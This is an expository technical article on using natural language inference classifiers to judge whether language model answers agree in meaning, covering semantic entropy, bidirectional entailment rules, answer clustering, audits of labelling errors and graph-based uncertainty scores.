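# Using natural language inference models to judge entailment between language model answers

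## What an entailment model computes when it compares two answers

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Computational linguists have long used it to test how well a program handles meaning. Since 2023 researchers have also used NLI classifiers to check whether a large language model's answers to the same question agree in meaning. A model that answers a question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, may give ten differently worded answers. If they all mean the same thing, the model is at least consistent. If their meanings differ, any one of them may be arbitrary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of arbitrary errors based on this idea. The detector cannot catch a misconception that the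 model repeats every time.

The idea depends on knowing which answers agree, and comparing strings is not enough to determine that. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the pair "10 cents" and "$0.10", and lists three tools for identifying answers that agree: an NLI classifier (the entailment model discussed here), a general language model prompted to act as judge, and embeddings, which turn each text into a vector so that a program can measure how close two vectors are.

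### The task and its three labels

An entailment model takes two texts in a fixed order. The premise is the text taken as true, and the hypothesis is the text judged against it. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if neither is the case. This three-way scheme appears as early as the FraCaS test suite of 1996, according to *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026). It was optional in the third of the public Recognizing Textual Entailment contests and became standard in the fourth. Contradictions made up only about 10% of the cases in the third contest, according to Voorhees in *Contradictions and Justifications*.

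Modern entailment models need far more examples than those contests supplied, and many are trained on MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The workers were to rely on the premise "and what you know about the world".

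The classifier learns from workers who wrote down what a reader would ordinarily take to follow, rather than what could be proved, and readers differ. In one pair from the dataset, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four people who checked the pair chose neutral and one chose entailment. Williams and colleagues had four workers besides the writer label every pair in the development and test sets. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of the pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 88.7% of the time. The training pairs were not checked this way, so each has only the label its writer intended.

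Blanck and colleagues considered several logical relations that the entailment label might stand for. If "a entails b" meant the "if a then b" of propositional logic, which is false only when a is true and b is false, the neutral label would never apply, because "if a then b" and "if a then not b" both hold when a is false, and one of them holds when a is true. A better candidate is that b holds in every possible situation in which a holds, where "possible" covers only situations reasonably like the real world, since annotators could draw on what they knew. Blanck and colleagues add the condition that a itself be possible, so that exactly one of the three labels fits any pair. This condition suits SNLI, the older dataset on which Williams and colleagues modelled MNLI, because every SNLI premise is the caption of a real photograph.

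Neutral is the least uniform label. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes it as a mixture of pairs on unrelated topics, pairs where something about ordinary usage blocks the inference, and pairs where the hypothesis is more specific than the premise. This makes the label hard to interpret when comparing answers, because an answer that adds a correct date to another answer and an answer about something else can both be labeled neutral.

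### One comparison, step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work follows. The first step is to join the question to each answer. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answers are "Paris." and "It's Paris.", the premise becomes "What is the capital of France? Paris." and the hypothesis becomes "What is the capital of France? It's Paris." The question is included because "Paris." alone implies nothing about France, but after the question it means that Paris is the capital of France. Later experiments test how much the question helps. The program then joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker to show where the premise ends, and passes it to the classifier.

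Kuhn and colleagues chose DeBERTa-large, a 2020 Microsoft model, as their classifier and used a version further trained on MNLI. The model splits the sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and revises the vectors in 24 successive layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector using information from all the others. Because both answers are in one sequence, the "Paris" in the premise and the "Paris" in the hypothesis influence each other from the first layer on. An embedding method instead compresses each answer into its own vector before comparing them.

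He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, compute the attention score between tokens i and j as a sum of three products:

$$A_{ij} = Q^{c}_{i}\cdot K^{c}_{j} \;+\; Q^{c}_{i}\cdot K^{r}_{\delta(i,j)} \;+\; K^{c}_{j}\cdot Q^{r}_{\delta(j,i)}$$

The vectors marked c encode the tokens' content, and those marked r encode their relative position, which is the distance and direction between them, given by δ. The first product compares content with content, and the other two compare content with relative position. Position therefore enters the computation throughout, and swapping the two answers gives the classifier a different input.

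After the last layer, a small final component reads the vector at the start of the sequence and produces three scores, $z_E$ for entailment, $z_N$ for neutral and $z_C$ for contradiction. The scores can be any numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

and likewise for the other two labels. Suppose the scores are 3, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they sum to one before rounding). The entailment probability of the ordered pair is 0.87. If a program needs a label, it takes the most probable one, here entailment.

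Entailment can be the top label with a probability barely above one third, if the other two labels split the rest evenly, so the label alone doesn't distinguish a clear case from a near tie. The classifier also has no fourth label for input that makes no sense, so the three probabilities sum to one even when it compares two strings of nonsense.

An entailment score of 0.87 can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for any p, a fraction p of the pairs it gives entailment probability p really are entailments. The softmax doesn't guarantee calibration, and the training data give some reason to doubt it. MNLI workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise, so a third of the raw pairs fall under each label, but the pairs formed from ten answers to one question need not be split evenly.

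The classifier labels MNLI pairs accurately. Microsoft's model card for the MNLI version of *DeBERTa* reports 91.3% accuracy on development pairs from the genres used in training and 91.1% on pairs from other genres. Both figures are slightly higher than the rate at which a single annotator matched the majority, so a good part of the remaining error may be disagreement among people. But crowd workers wrote these pairs to order, with premises averaging 22 words, and they look rather different from a question followed by a one-word answer.

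The published accounts misstate the model's size. Kuhn and colleagues give DeBERTa-large 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and Farquhar and colleagues repeat the figure. It appears to belong to a larger version. The large model has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, according to He and colleagues, who give 1.5 billion parameters for a separate model with 48 layers. Microsoft's *DeBERTa* card for a 48-layer version lists the same total. The card for the MNLI version, Microsoft's *deberta-large-mnli*, lists no count, but the model's weights file is 1.62 gigabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 405 million parameters, a little over a quarter of the published figure. The error does not affect the experimental results. If anything, it strengthens Kuhn and colleagues' argument that the method takes little computation, since the comparisons run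 on a smaller model than they thought.

### Both orders, and two rules for a match

Entailment can hold in only one direction, as living in Paris implies living in France but not the reverse. Trained classifiers learn this. Blanck and colleagues took 3,094 test pairs that their classifier had correctly labelled as entailments and reversed each one. The classifier labelled 8.4% of the reversed pairs as entailment and 89.1% as neutral. The pairs came from SNLI, where workers wrote captions that had to follow from a given caption, which is easiest to do by leaving something out. Answers to the same question should entail each other far more often, but entailment in one direction is still weak evidence that two answers mean the same thing.

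Contradiction should be symmetrical, at least in ordinary speech, so if "Rome" rules out "Paris", then "Paris" should rule out "Rome". But in the same experiment, reversing a contradictory pair gave contradiction in only 79.5% of cases and neutral in 20.1%. Some of this comes from the data. Blanck and colleagues read 50 of the pairs that had turned neutral, and in half of them the premise and hypothesis referred to people in an unnatural order, with "the man" before "a man". Whatever the cause, running the model in only one order will miss some contradictions, so a program comparing two answers runs it in both and gets two labels per pair.

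The usual way to combine the labels is strict bidirectional entailment, which counts two answers as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. A single neutral label is therefore enough to keep them apart. Kuhn and colleagues adopted this rule, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also uses it, following what it describes as previous practice. A looser rule, non-defeating entailment, counts two answers as a match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Of the six possible pairs of labels, ignoring order, the two rules treat only one differently, entailment in one direction and neutral in the other.

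*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) includes two answers to the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. One is "Charles Darwin," and the other is a full sentence that names Darwin and adds that he published the book in 1859. The long answer entails the short one. The short answer doesn't give the date, so the proper label in that direction is neutral. The two answers therefore count as different meanings under the strict rule but as the same meaning under the non-defeating rule.

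The looser verdict looks clearly better for someone who asked only about the author, but the non-defeating rule can violate a basic property of sameness of meaning. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should mean the same as C. But if a third answer names Darwin and dates the book to 1869, the short answer matches both long ones under this rule, even though the long ones contradict each other. The grouping can then depend on which answers the program compares, and the usual algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. With perfect labels, the strict rule avoids this problem, because if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

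People also distinguish two-way entailment from sameness of meaning. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports on a corpus of sentence pairs in which annotators marked paraphrase and entailment separately. Of the pairs they marked as paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in one direction only, and 8% in neither. In one of the pairs with neither, one sentence referred to getting something and the other to having a higher chance of getting it. Annotators marked 94% of the pairs with two-way entailment as paraphrases, and 52% of the pairs with one-way entailment.

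These percentages imply that, with perfect entailment labels, strict matching would find 64% of the paraphrases, and 94% of its matches would be correct. Non-defeating matching would find 92% of the paraphrases, but only about three in four of its matches would be correct. These figures may not transfer to answers to a shared question, which are a narrower kind of text than this corpus. They do suggest that, even with a perfect classifier, the choice of rule trades missed matches against false ones.

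### From matches to an uncertainty score

Once a program has decided which answers match, it can put them into clusters, each treated as having one meaning, and measure how widely the language model's answers spread over the clusters. Kuhn and colleagues called their measure semantic entropy. Write x for the question, s for an answer and c for a cluster. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of those sums:

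$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94 (with natural logarithms). Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, because most of the model's uncertainty was about phrasing.

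Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the sum runs over the clusters found in a sample. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to one. They also define a discrete version for models whose developers do not reveal token probabilities, in which p(c | x) is the share of sampled answers that fall in the cluster. With ten answers, the discrete score ranges from 0, when all ten share a cluster, to 2.30, when each is in its own cluster.

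The matching rule directly affects semantic entropy. Suppose five of ten sampled answers are "Charles Darwin." and the other five are the sentence with the date. Strict matching gives two clusters of five and a semantic entropy of 0.69, while non-defeating matching gives one cluster and an entropy of 0. All ten answers name the same author, yet strict matching gives the same entropy as if five of them had named somebody else.

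Researchers test such uncertainty scores on questions with known answers, usually by measuring AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer scores above every right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy computed without regard to meaning, across 30 combinations of tasks and language models. GPT-3.5, a general language model, judged entailment in these experiments.

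AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or compressing them all into a narrow range without reordering them, doesn't change it. A method can therefore reach a high AUROC even if its entailment model's probabilities are very inaccurate, so a high AUROC is not evidence that pairs scored 0.87 are entailments 87% of the time.

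## Grouping short answers by meaning: the 2023 semantic entropy experiment

Semantic entropy is only as reliable as the clusters used to calculate it. In their 2023 experiment, Kuhn and colleagues therefore tested both whether their program grouped the right answers together and whether the resulting entropy identified the questions that a language model got wrong. They tested four models from OPT, an openly available family of language models, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The largest model they could run had 30 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, which the model answered from memory, usually in a word or a short phrase. CoQA asks about a paragraph that the model was given, and its reference answers vary more in length.

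For each question, the experiment used ten of the model's answers to predict whether an eleventh was correct. The model generated the ten with some randomness, and these went into the clusters. It generated the eleventh by searching for highly probable wording. The program graded only the eleventh, counting it as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer.

### The clustering procedure

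The program takes the ten answers one at a time:

1. The first answer starts the first cluster and remains its representative.
2. The program pairs the next answer with the representative of the first cluster and runs the entailment model twice, once in each order, with the question in front of both answers.
3. If both labels are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster. If not, the program tries the representative of the next cluster.
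4. An answer that matches no representative starts a cluster of its own and becomes its representative.

The printed pseudocode lacks an instruction to stop after a match. Someone who followed it literally would create a new cluster for every answer, even one that had already joined an existing cluster, and end up with ten clusters however well the answers agreed. The comments beside the pseudocode make the intention clear enough.

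Comparing each answer only with cluster representatives saves work, but it assumes that an answer matching one member of a cluster would match all of them. The saving depends on how much the answers agree. If all ten differ, the program compares the tenth with nine representatives, the ninth with eight, and so on, for a total of 45 pairs and 90 classifier runs. In general, M answers need at most M(M − 1)/2 pairs. If all ten agree, the program compares nine pairs and runs the classifier 18 times. With four clusters, it compares between 12 and 30 pairs, depending on the order of the answers.

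Kuhn and colleagues usually found fewer clusters than that. The table below shows their results for the largest model. The last column gives an alternative score that ignores meaning and averages over the length of each answer, so that long answers don't look uncertain just because they are long.

| Dataset | Mean clusters, correct answer | Mean clusters, wrong answer | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, number of clusters | AUROC, length-normalised entropy |
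|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

On TriviaQA, counting the clusters does nearly as well as computing their entropy, so most of the useful signal there comes from the grouping. The probabilities add much more on CoQA. Semantic entropy's advantage over the length-normalised score is modest on both datasets, at about 2.6 and 1.4 points, but Kuhn and colleagues found that it grew as they sampled more answers.

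They thought the comparisons took little compute, because the classifier is much smaller than the language model, fewer than 20 answers per question are often enough, and those answers tend to fall into few clusters. That holds for one question at a time, but a large evaluation can still be slow on a modest machine. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, had 297,463 pairs of answers to compare and switched to a smaller entailment model because DeBERTa-large was too slow on the available hardware. The smaller model made some odd mistakes, described below.

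### The price of one wrong label

To show what clustering does, Kuhn and colleagues set two cases side by side. In the first, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. These are three different cities, so clustering changes nothing, and the entropy is

$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.4\ln 0.4 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 \approx 0.94$$

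The second case is the earlier example with "It's Paris" in place of "Rome", where merging the first two answers lowered the entropy to 0.33. The language model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the entailment model classifies one pair of answers. If it wrongly classified "Rome" and "Paris" as equivalent, the entropy would be 0.33 instead of the correct 0.94, understating the language model's uncertainty about which city is the answer.

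The program can also make the opposite mistake and separate answers that mean the same thing. Suppose ten answers all share one meaning and the program wrongly splits one off. The clusters then hold nine answers and one, and the discrete entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural) instead of 0. A model that answered Paris nine times and London once would get the same score. Wrongly splitting off a second answer into its own cluster would raise the score to 0.64. Questions whose answers all land in one cluster tie at 0, so a single wrong split moves a question above all of them in the ranking that AUROC measures.

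The penalty is larger under the formula that Kuhn and colleagues give for estimating semantic entropy from a sample. It gives all the clusters equal weight, whatever their probabilities:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here |C| is the number of clusters. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is 1.20, nearly four times the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased. It would be if it averaged over randomly drawn answers, because likely meanings would then appear more often, but the procedure counts each cluster only once. The 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues went back to weighting each cluster by its probability.

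### How often the labels were right

To check the entailment model, Kuhn and colleagues took 300 samples from each dataset, with answers from a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, and labelled by hand whether the answers meant the same. The entailment model's judgements matched theirs on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples. For CoQA they report 95.5% in the main text and 95.3% in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because 286 out of 300 is 95.3% and no whole number out of 300 gives 95.5%. Given the sample size, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 89% to 95% for TriviaQA and 92% to 97% for CoQA.

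These figures are good, but less impressive than they look. If nine of ten answers share a meaning, then 36 of the 45 pairs match, and a program that called every pair a match would be 80% accurate. CoQA questions averaged fewer than two clusters, so matching pairs were probably the large majority there. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many errors were wrong splits and how many were wrong merges, which would show how much the entailment model improved on this trivial rule.

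Accuracy on pairs also does not translate directly into accuracy on whole questions. Ten equivalent answers end up together only if all nine comparisons with the first answer succeed. If each comparison failed independently 4.7% of the time, about 35% of such questions would contain at least one wrong split. The actual rate appears to have been lower. Correctly answered CoQA questions had 1.27 clusters on average, so at most 27% of them had more than one cluster, and some of those extra clusters must reflect real disagreement. The most likely explanation is that many of the ten answers were word-for-word repeats, so the errors were concentrated in a few questions.

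A later test, reported in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, separates the two situations. One annotator sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning. The questions all had several correct answers, as "Name a continent on Earth" does. A newer DeBERTa classifier compared the answers without seeing the question. The clustering wrongly separated 11% of the pairs when the annotator found only one meaning, and disagreed with the annotator on 15% of the pairs when there were several. These results, on questions that invite varied answers, are noticeably worse than those of the 2023 check.

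The 2023 classifier's accuracy also fell sharply when the language model's answers stopped making sense. This happened at a high sampling temperature. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before choosing each word, so a high temperature evens out the probabilities and makes unlikely words more common. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5 on both datasets. At 1.5 on CoQA, the length-normalised score did better than semantic entropy. To find out why, they checked 100 of the classifier's judgements by hand and found that only 61% were correct. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the paragraph.

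The fall is unsurprising, since an entailment model has no label for nonsense. A human labeller doesn't have much more to go on, and some of the missing 39 points may reflect pairs with no clearly right verdict. The problem seems to lie more in the incoherent answers than in the temperature that produced them here. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted the temperature to data for three newer models and got values between 1.00 and 2.41. A Qwen model apparently benefited from a temperature of 2.41, which would have made OPT's answers incoherent. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.769 at that temperature with the discrete form of semantic entropy, against 0.749 at 0.5.

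### Why the order of the answers can matter

If every label were correct, strict bidirectional entailment would be transitive, and any member of a cluster could represent it equally well. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation falls short of this. The classifier makes mistakes and is slightly "soft", accepting some pairs that are not quite equivalent. Small differences can then add up, so A may be close enough in meaning to B, and B to C, while A is too far from C.

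Chejarla gives an example using a rule for dates in which a missing month or day matches anything. Under this rule, "2000" matches both "2000-01-01" and "2000-02-02", which do not match each other. When the procedure above clusters these three answers, the result depends on their order. If "2000" comes first, it becomes the representative, both full dates join it, and the entropy is 0. If either full date comes first, the other cannot join it, so there are two clusters and the entropy is 0.64. Four of the six possible orders give the second result, even though the answers and their pairwise matches are the same. The procedure treats the 2023 classifier's accidental leniency in the same way as the date rule's deliberate leniency.

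Kuhn and colleagues reply that this was not a noticeable problem in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they read the output. They left the matter to future clustering algorithms. Their view is plausible for their data, since the answers were short and most questions had few clusters, but it rests on an impression. They could easily have tested it by shuffling each set of ten answers and counting how often the clusters changed, but they report no such count.

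One way to remove the dependence on order is to compare every pair of answers and group all those connected by a chain of matches. *HEDGE* (2025) and *VISTA* (2026), both about models that answer questions about images, use versions of this. The three dates would always form one cluster. However, the program must compare all 45 pairs for every question, and one false match can do far more damage. If five answers are "Paris" and five are "Rome", 25 pairs have one answer from each group, and a false match on any of them merges the two groups, reducing the entropy from 0.69 to 0. If each of these pairs had an independent 1% chance of a false match, this would happen to about 22% of such questions. The 2023 procedure compares the second city's answers with only the first city's representative, so each false match misplaces a single answer. *HEDGE* adds a filter for contradictions to avoid merging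 opposite answers.

Chaining is safer when the classifier tends to split answers wrongly, and using representatives is safer when it tends to merge them wrongly. Two audits from 2026 provide evidence about which error is more common.

### Two audits from 2026

Lamb and colleagues used the same clustering method and tested whether it still worked with a current language model. They drew 100 questions from Natural Questions, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each one ten times, and clustered the answers with a larger DeBERTa model than the 2023 experiment used. They then asked Claude 4.5 whether each cluster contained only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and reviewed its judgments by hand. The clustering was accurate in 94% of cases. Most of the errors were refusals that all meant "I don't know" but ended up in separate clusters because Llama had worded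 them differently.

If the 94% refers to whole questions, as the design suggests, it is a stronger result than 94% of pairs would be, because a single misgrouped answer among ten would make the whole question a failure. The figure has a margin of error of several points either way, and the reviewers saw Claude's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Splitting refusals into different groups is a fairly harmless error for anyone who only wants to catch wrong answers. It raises the uncertainty score on questions the model could not answer, where a high score is useful, and may even inflate the AUROC.

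Lamb and colleagues' good results may be partly due to the cleaning they do before clustering. They found that entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and tend to match dates that are close but different, such as 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988. Their program therefore rewrites all numbers as digits and all dates in one standard format. Numbers and dates are common short answers, so the 2023 procedure will probably produce somewhat worse clusters without this cleaning.

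Chejarla found the opposite error, wrong merges, with the small DeBERTa mentioned earlier. The experiment covered eight openly available language models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that models answer from memory. One rater examined 200 of the 9,812 pairs that the entailment model had merged, and judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. About 8% of the classifier's merges were therefore false, on the kind of answer the method was designed for. Ten of the 16 were pairs of different names, including "kiwano" with "kiwi" and "bagpuss" with "casper". The audit covered only merged pairs, so it could not have found wrong splits.

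Chejarla also grouped answers by exact match, after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and this worked better than the entailment model. With five answers per question, semantic entropy's AUROC on the two datasets was 0.824 with exact matching and 0.808 with the entailment model. Every other score based on agreement was also lower with the entailment model, by between 1.1 and 2.6 points. The prompt asked for the answer alone on a labelled line, so variants like "It's Paris" would seldom have arisen, and the entailment model merged only about 3% of the pairs it compared. It therefore had few chances to improve the grouping, and it could wrongly merge different names. Chejarla expects that a larger model would avoid most of these false merges, but did not measure how much of the drop they caused.

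Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with entropies over strings, a measure of word overlap, and the model's own estimate of whether it was right. They did not test a baseline that tidies up the answer strings and compares them directly. That method is a serious alternative to entailment when a prompt can limit answers to a bare name or number, and it takes almost no computation. Entailment is more useful when the model is free to choose its phrasing.

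### What agreement among ten answers is worth

Even if the clustering is perfect, finding all ten answers in one cluster is only limited evidence that the model has a settled answer. An answer the model gives 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* confirms that entropy computed from ten answers tends to be too low for this reason. Wrongly splitting answers that have the same meaning raises the entropy, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but they may not occur on the same questions.

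An answer is more likely to be true when a model gives it consistently. Across six tasks in Chejarla's data, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, ten samples from the same model agreed completely on 67.6% of questions. Their shared answer was wrong 6.3% of the time, almost three quarters less often than the models' overall error rate of 23.6%. These unanimous wrong answers made up 19% of all errors, and no improvement in clustering could have caught them, because the samples really did agree.

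Chejarla found that when a model's most probable answer to a TriviaQA question was wrong, a fresh sample from the same model repeated it 46% of the time, while a model of similar size from another developer gave the same wrong answer 22% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than the same amount of agreement among samples from one model. The entailment model can compare answers from two models in the same way as answers from one.

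Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. In the 2023 experiment, correctly answered TriviaQA questions had 1.89 clusters on average, so the model often gave answers with different meanings to questions it got right. For a question like "Name a continent on Earth", a language model could give seven different correct answers, and the better the entailment model separated them, the more uncertain the language model would appear.

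## Using the entailment probability instead of the label

Clustering uses only the label from each comparison, so it treats two answers with an entailment probability of 0.51 in both directions the same as two with 0.99. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the entailment probabilities directly, without clustering. Its method needs only the text of the answers, not the language model's token probabilities.

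### Similarity from entailment or from contradiction

Lin and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, and ran the entailment model on every ordered pair of answers. With answer i as the premise and answer j as the hypothesis, they tried defining the similarity $a_{ij}$ as either the probability of entailment or one minus the probability of contradiction.

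The two similarities differ in how they treat "neutral". Suppose the model compares two answers on unrelated topics and gives probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The similarity from entailment is 0.05, while the similarity from contradiction, which is one minus the contradiction probability, is 0.95. Similarity from entailment is therefore a graded version of the strict rule. Similarity from contradiction is laxer even than non-defeating entailment, because two answers can count as nearly identical when neither entails the other. *Semantic Density* (2024) avoids the choice by computing an expected distance between two answers from the probabilities of all three labels.

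Either similarity can change when the answers swap places, so Lin and colleagues averaged the two directions:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + a_{ji}}{2}$$

For comparison, they also measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which doesn't use a classifier. It is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words in the two together.

### A soft count of meanings

The answers and their weights form a graph, in which each answer is a point and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two points. The degree of an answer, $d_i$, is the sum of its weights. With the weights in a matrix W and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, the normalised graph Laplacian is

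$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

In plain words, the program divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two answers' degrees, which stops well-connected answers from dominating, and subtracts the result from the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). For m answers, the Laplacian has m eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how the graph hangs together. The useful fact about them is that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Weak links between groups push some of the zeros up a little. Lin and colleagues' score adds up how far each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ falls below 1:

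$$U_{EigV} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

A completely separate group adds 1 to the score, and an almost separate group adds a little less.

Suppose three answers have $w_{AB} = 0.9$ and $w_{AC} = w_{BC} = 0.1$, and each answer has a weight of 1 with itself. The degrees are 2.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.2 for C. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.22 and 0.95, so the score is 1 + 0.78 + 0.05, or about 1.83. Hard clustering would group A and B together and count 2 meanings. The soft count is lower because C is slightly similar to the other two, although the small difference between A and B partly offsets this.

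As long as no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the score equals the sum of $1/d_i$ over the answers, here 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1.2. This sum shows why the score acts as a count of clusters. If every weight were 0 or 1, each answer in a cluster of five would have degree 5 and contribute 1/5, so the cluster would add exactly 1 to the score.

The score depends on the weight each answer has with itself. Lin and colleagues sum each answer's degree over all the answers, including itself, and Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, write the usual similarity matrix with ones on its diagonal. Without the self-weights, the eigenvalues in the example would be 0, 1.1 and 1.9. Only the first is below 1, so the score would be 1.00, as if all three answers agreed.

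The graph also removes the dependence on the order of the answers. Among Chejarla's three dates, "2000" matches two full dates that do not match each other. With weights of 1 for the matches and 0 for the mismatch, $U_{EigV}$ is 1.5 in every order. However, the program must compare every pair of answers.

Lin and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer, which they measure by the answer's degree. In the three-answer example, C has the lowest degree, so it gets the lowest confidence.

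Lin and colleagues tested these measures with several language models on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions. Similarity based on entailment usually did better than similarity based on contradiction, and the number of clusters did far worse than the graph scores. The result for contradiction makes sense, because a low contradiction probability doesn't distinguish an answer that agrees from one that changes the subject. More surprisingly, word overlap came close to entailment. They also tuned the entailment model's temperature, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme, so the weights in their graph were not necessarily the classifier's default probabilities. Errors in the probabilities carry through to the score.

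### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also build a graph of answers in *Kernel Language Entropy*, but their preferred version uses the labels rather than the probabilities. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the weight of a pair is the sum of its two scores. Two answers that entail each other therefore get 2, and a pair with entailment in one direction and neutral in the other gets 1.5.

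The next step turns the weights into a kernel, a matrix of similarities that takes the whole graph into account. Nikitin and colleagues got their best results with the heat kernel,

$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W$$

where this L is the ordinary Laplacian, without the normalisation. The name comes from physics. If one answer starts out hot and heat flows along the links for a time t, the kernel gives the amount that reaches each of the others. Two answers can therefore become similar through a third, even if their own link is weak. The program then rescales K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues of K:

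$$KLE = -\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The following values show the effect in a simple case, with ten answers and the same relation between every pair. They use t = 0.3, one of the defaults Nikitin and colleagues suggest.

| Relation between every two answers | Clusters under the strict rule | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment both ways | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
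| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 10 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Neutral both ways | 10 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction both ways | 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy is the same for the last three rows. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure generalises semantic entropy, in the sense that for any clustering, some kernel has an entropy equal to the semantic entropy. That kernel has a block for each cluster and zeros elsewhere. The heat kernel differs from it, as the 0.15 in the first row shows.

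The comparison covered 12 language models and five datasets, or 60 combinations, and used the same DeBERTa classifier as the 2023 experiment. The models had to answer in a single complete sentence. Kernel Language Entropy with the heat kernel beat semantic entropy in significantly more of the combinations than expected by chance. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Kernel Language Entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA, against 0.77 for semantic entropy, and 0.76 against 0.62 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. With Falcon 40B Instruct, its AUROC was only 0.01 higher than that of semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 0.02 lower on Natural Questions, both within the margin of error.

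The advantage was clear for models trained to follow instructions and marginal for the others. Nikitin and colleagues also examined the questions where the two scores disagreed most. On one of these, Llama answered correctly, but the strict rule found only two of its answers equivalent. They took such cases as a sign that the advantage grows as answers become longer and more nuanced.

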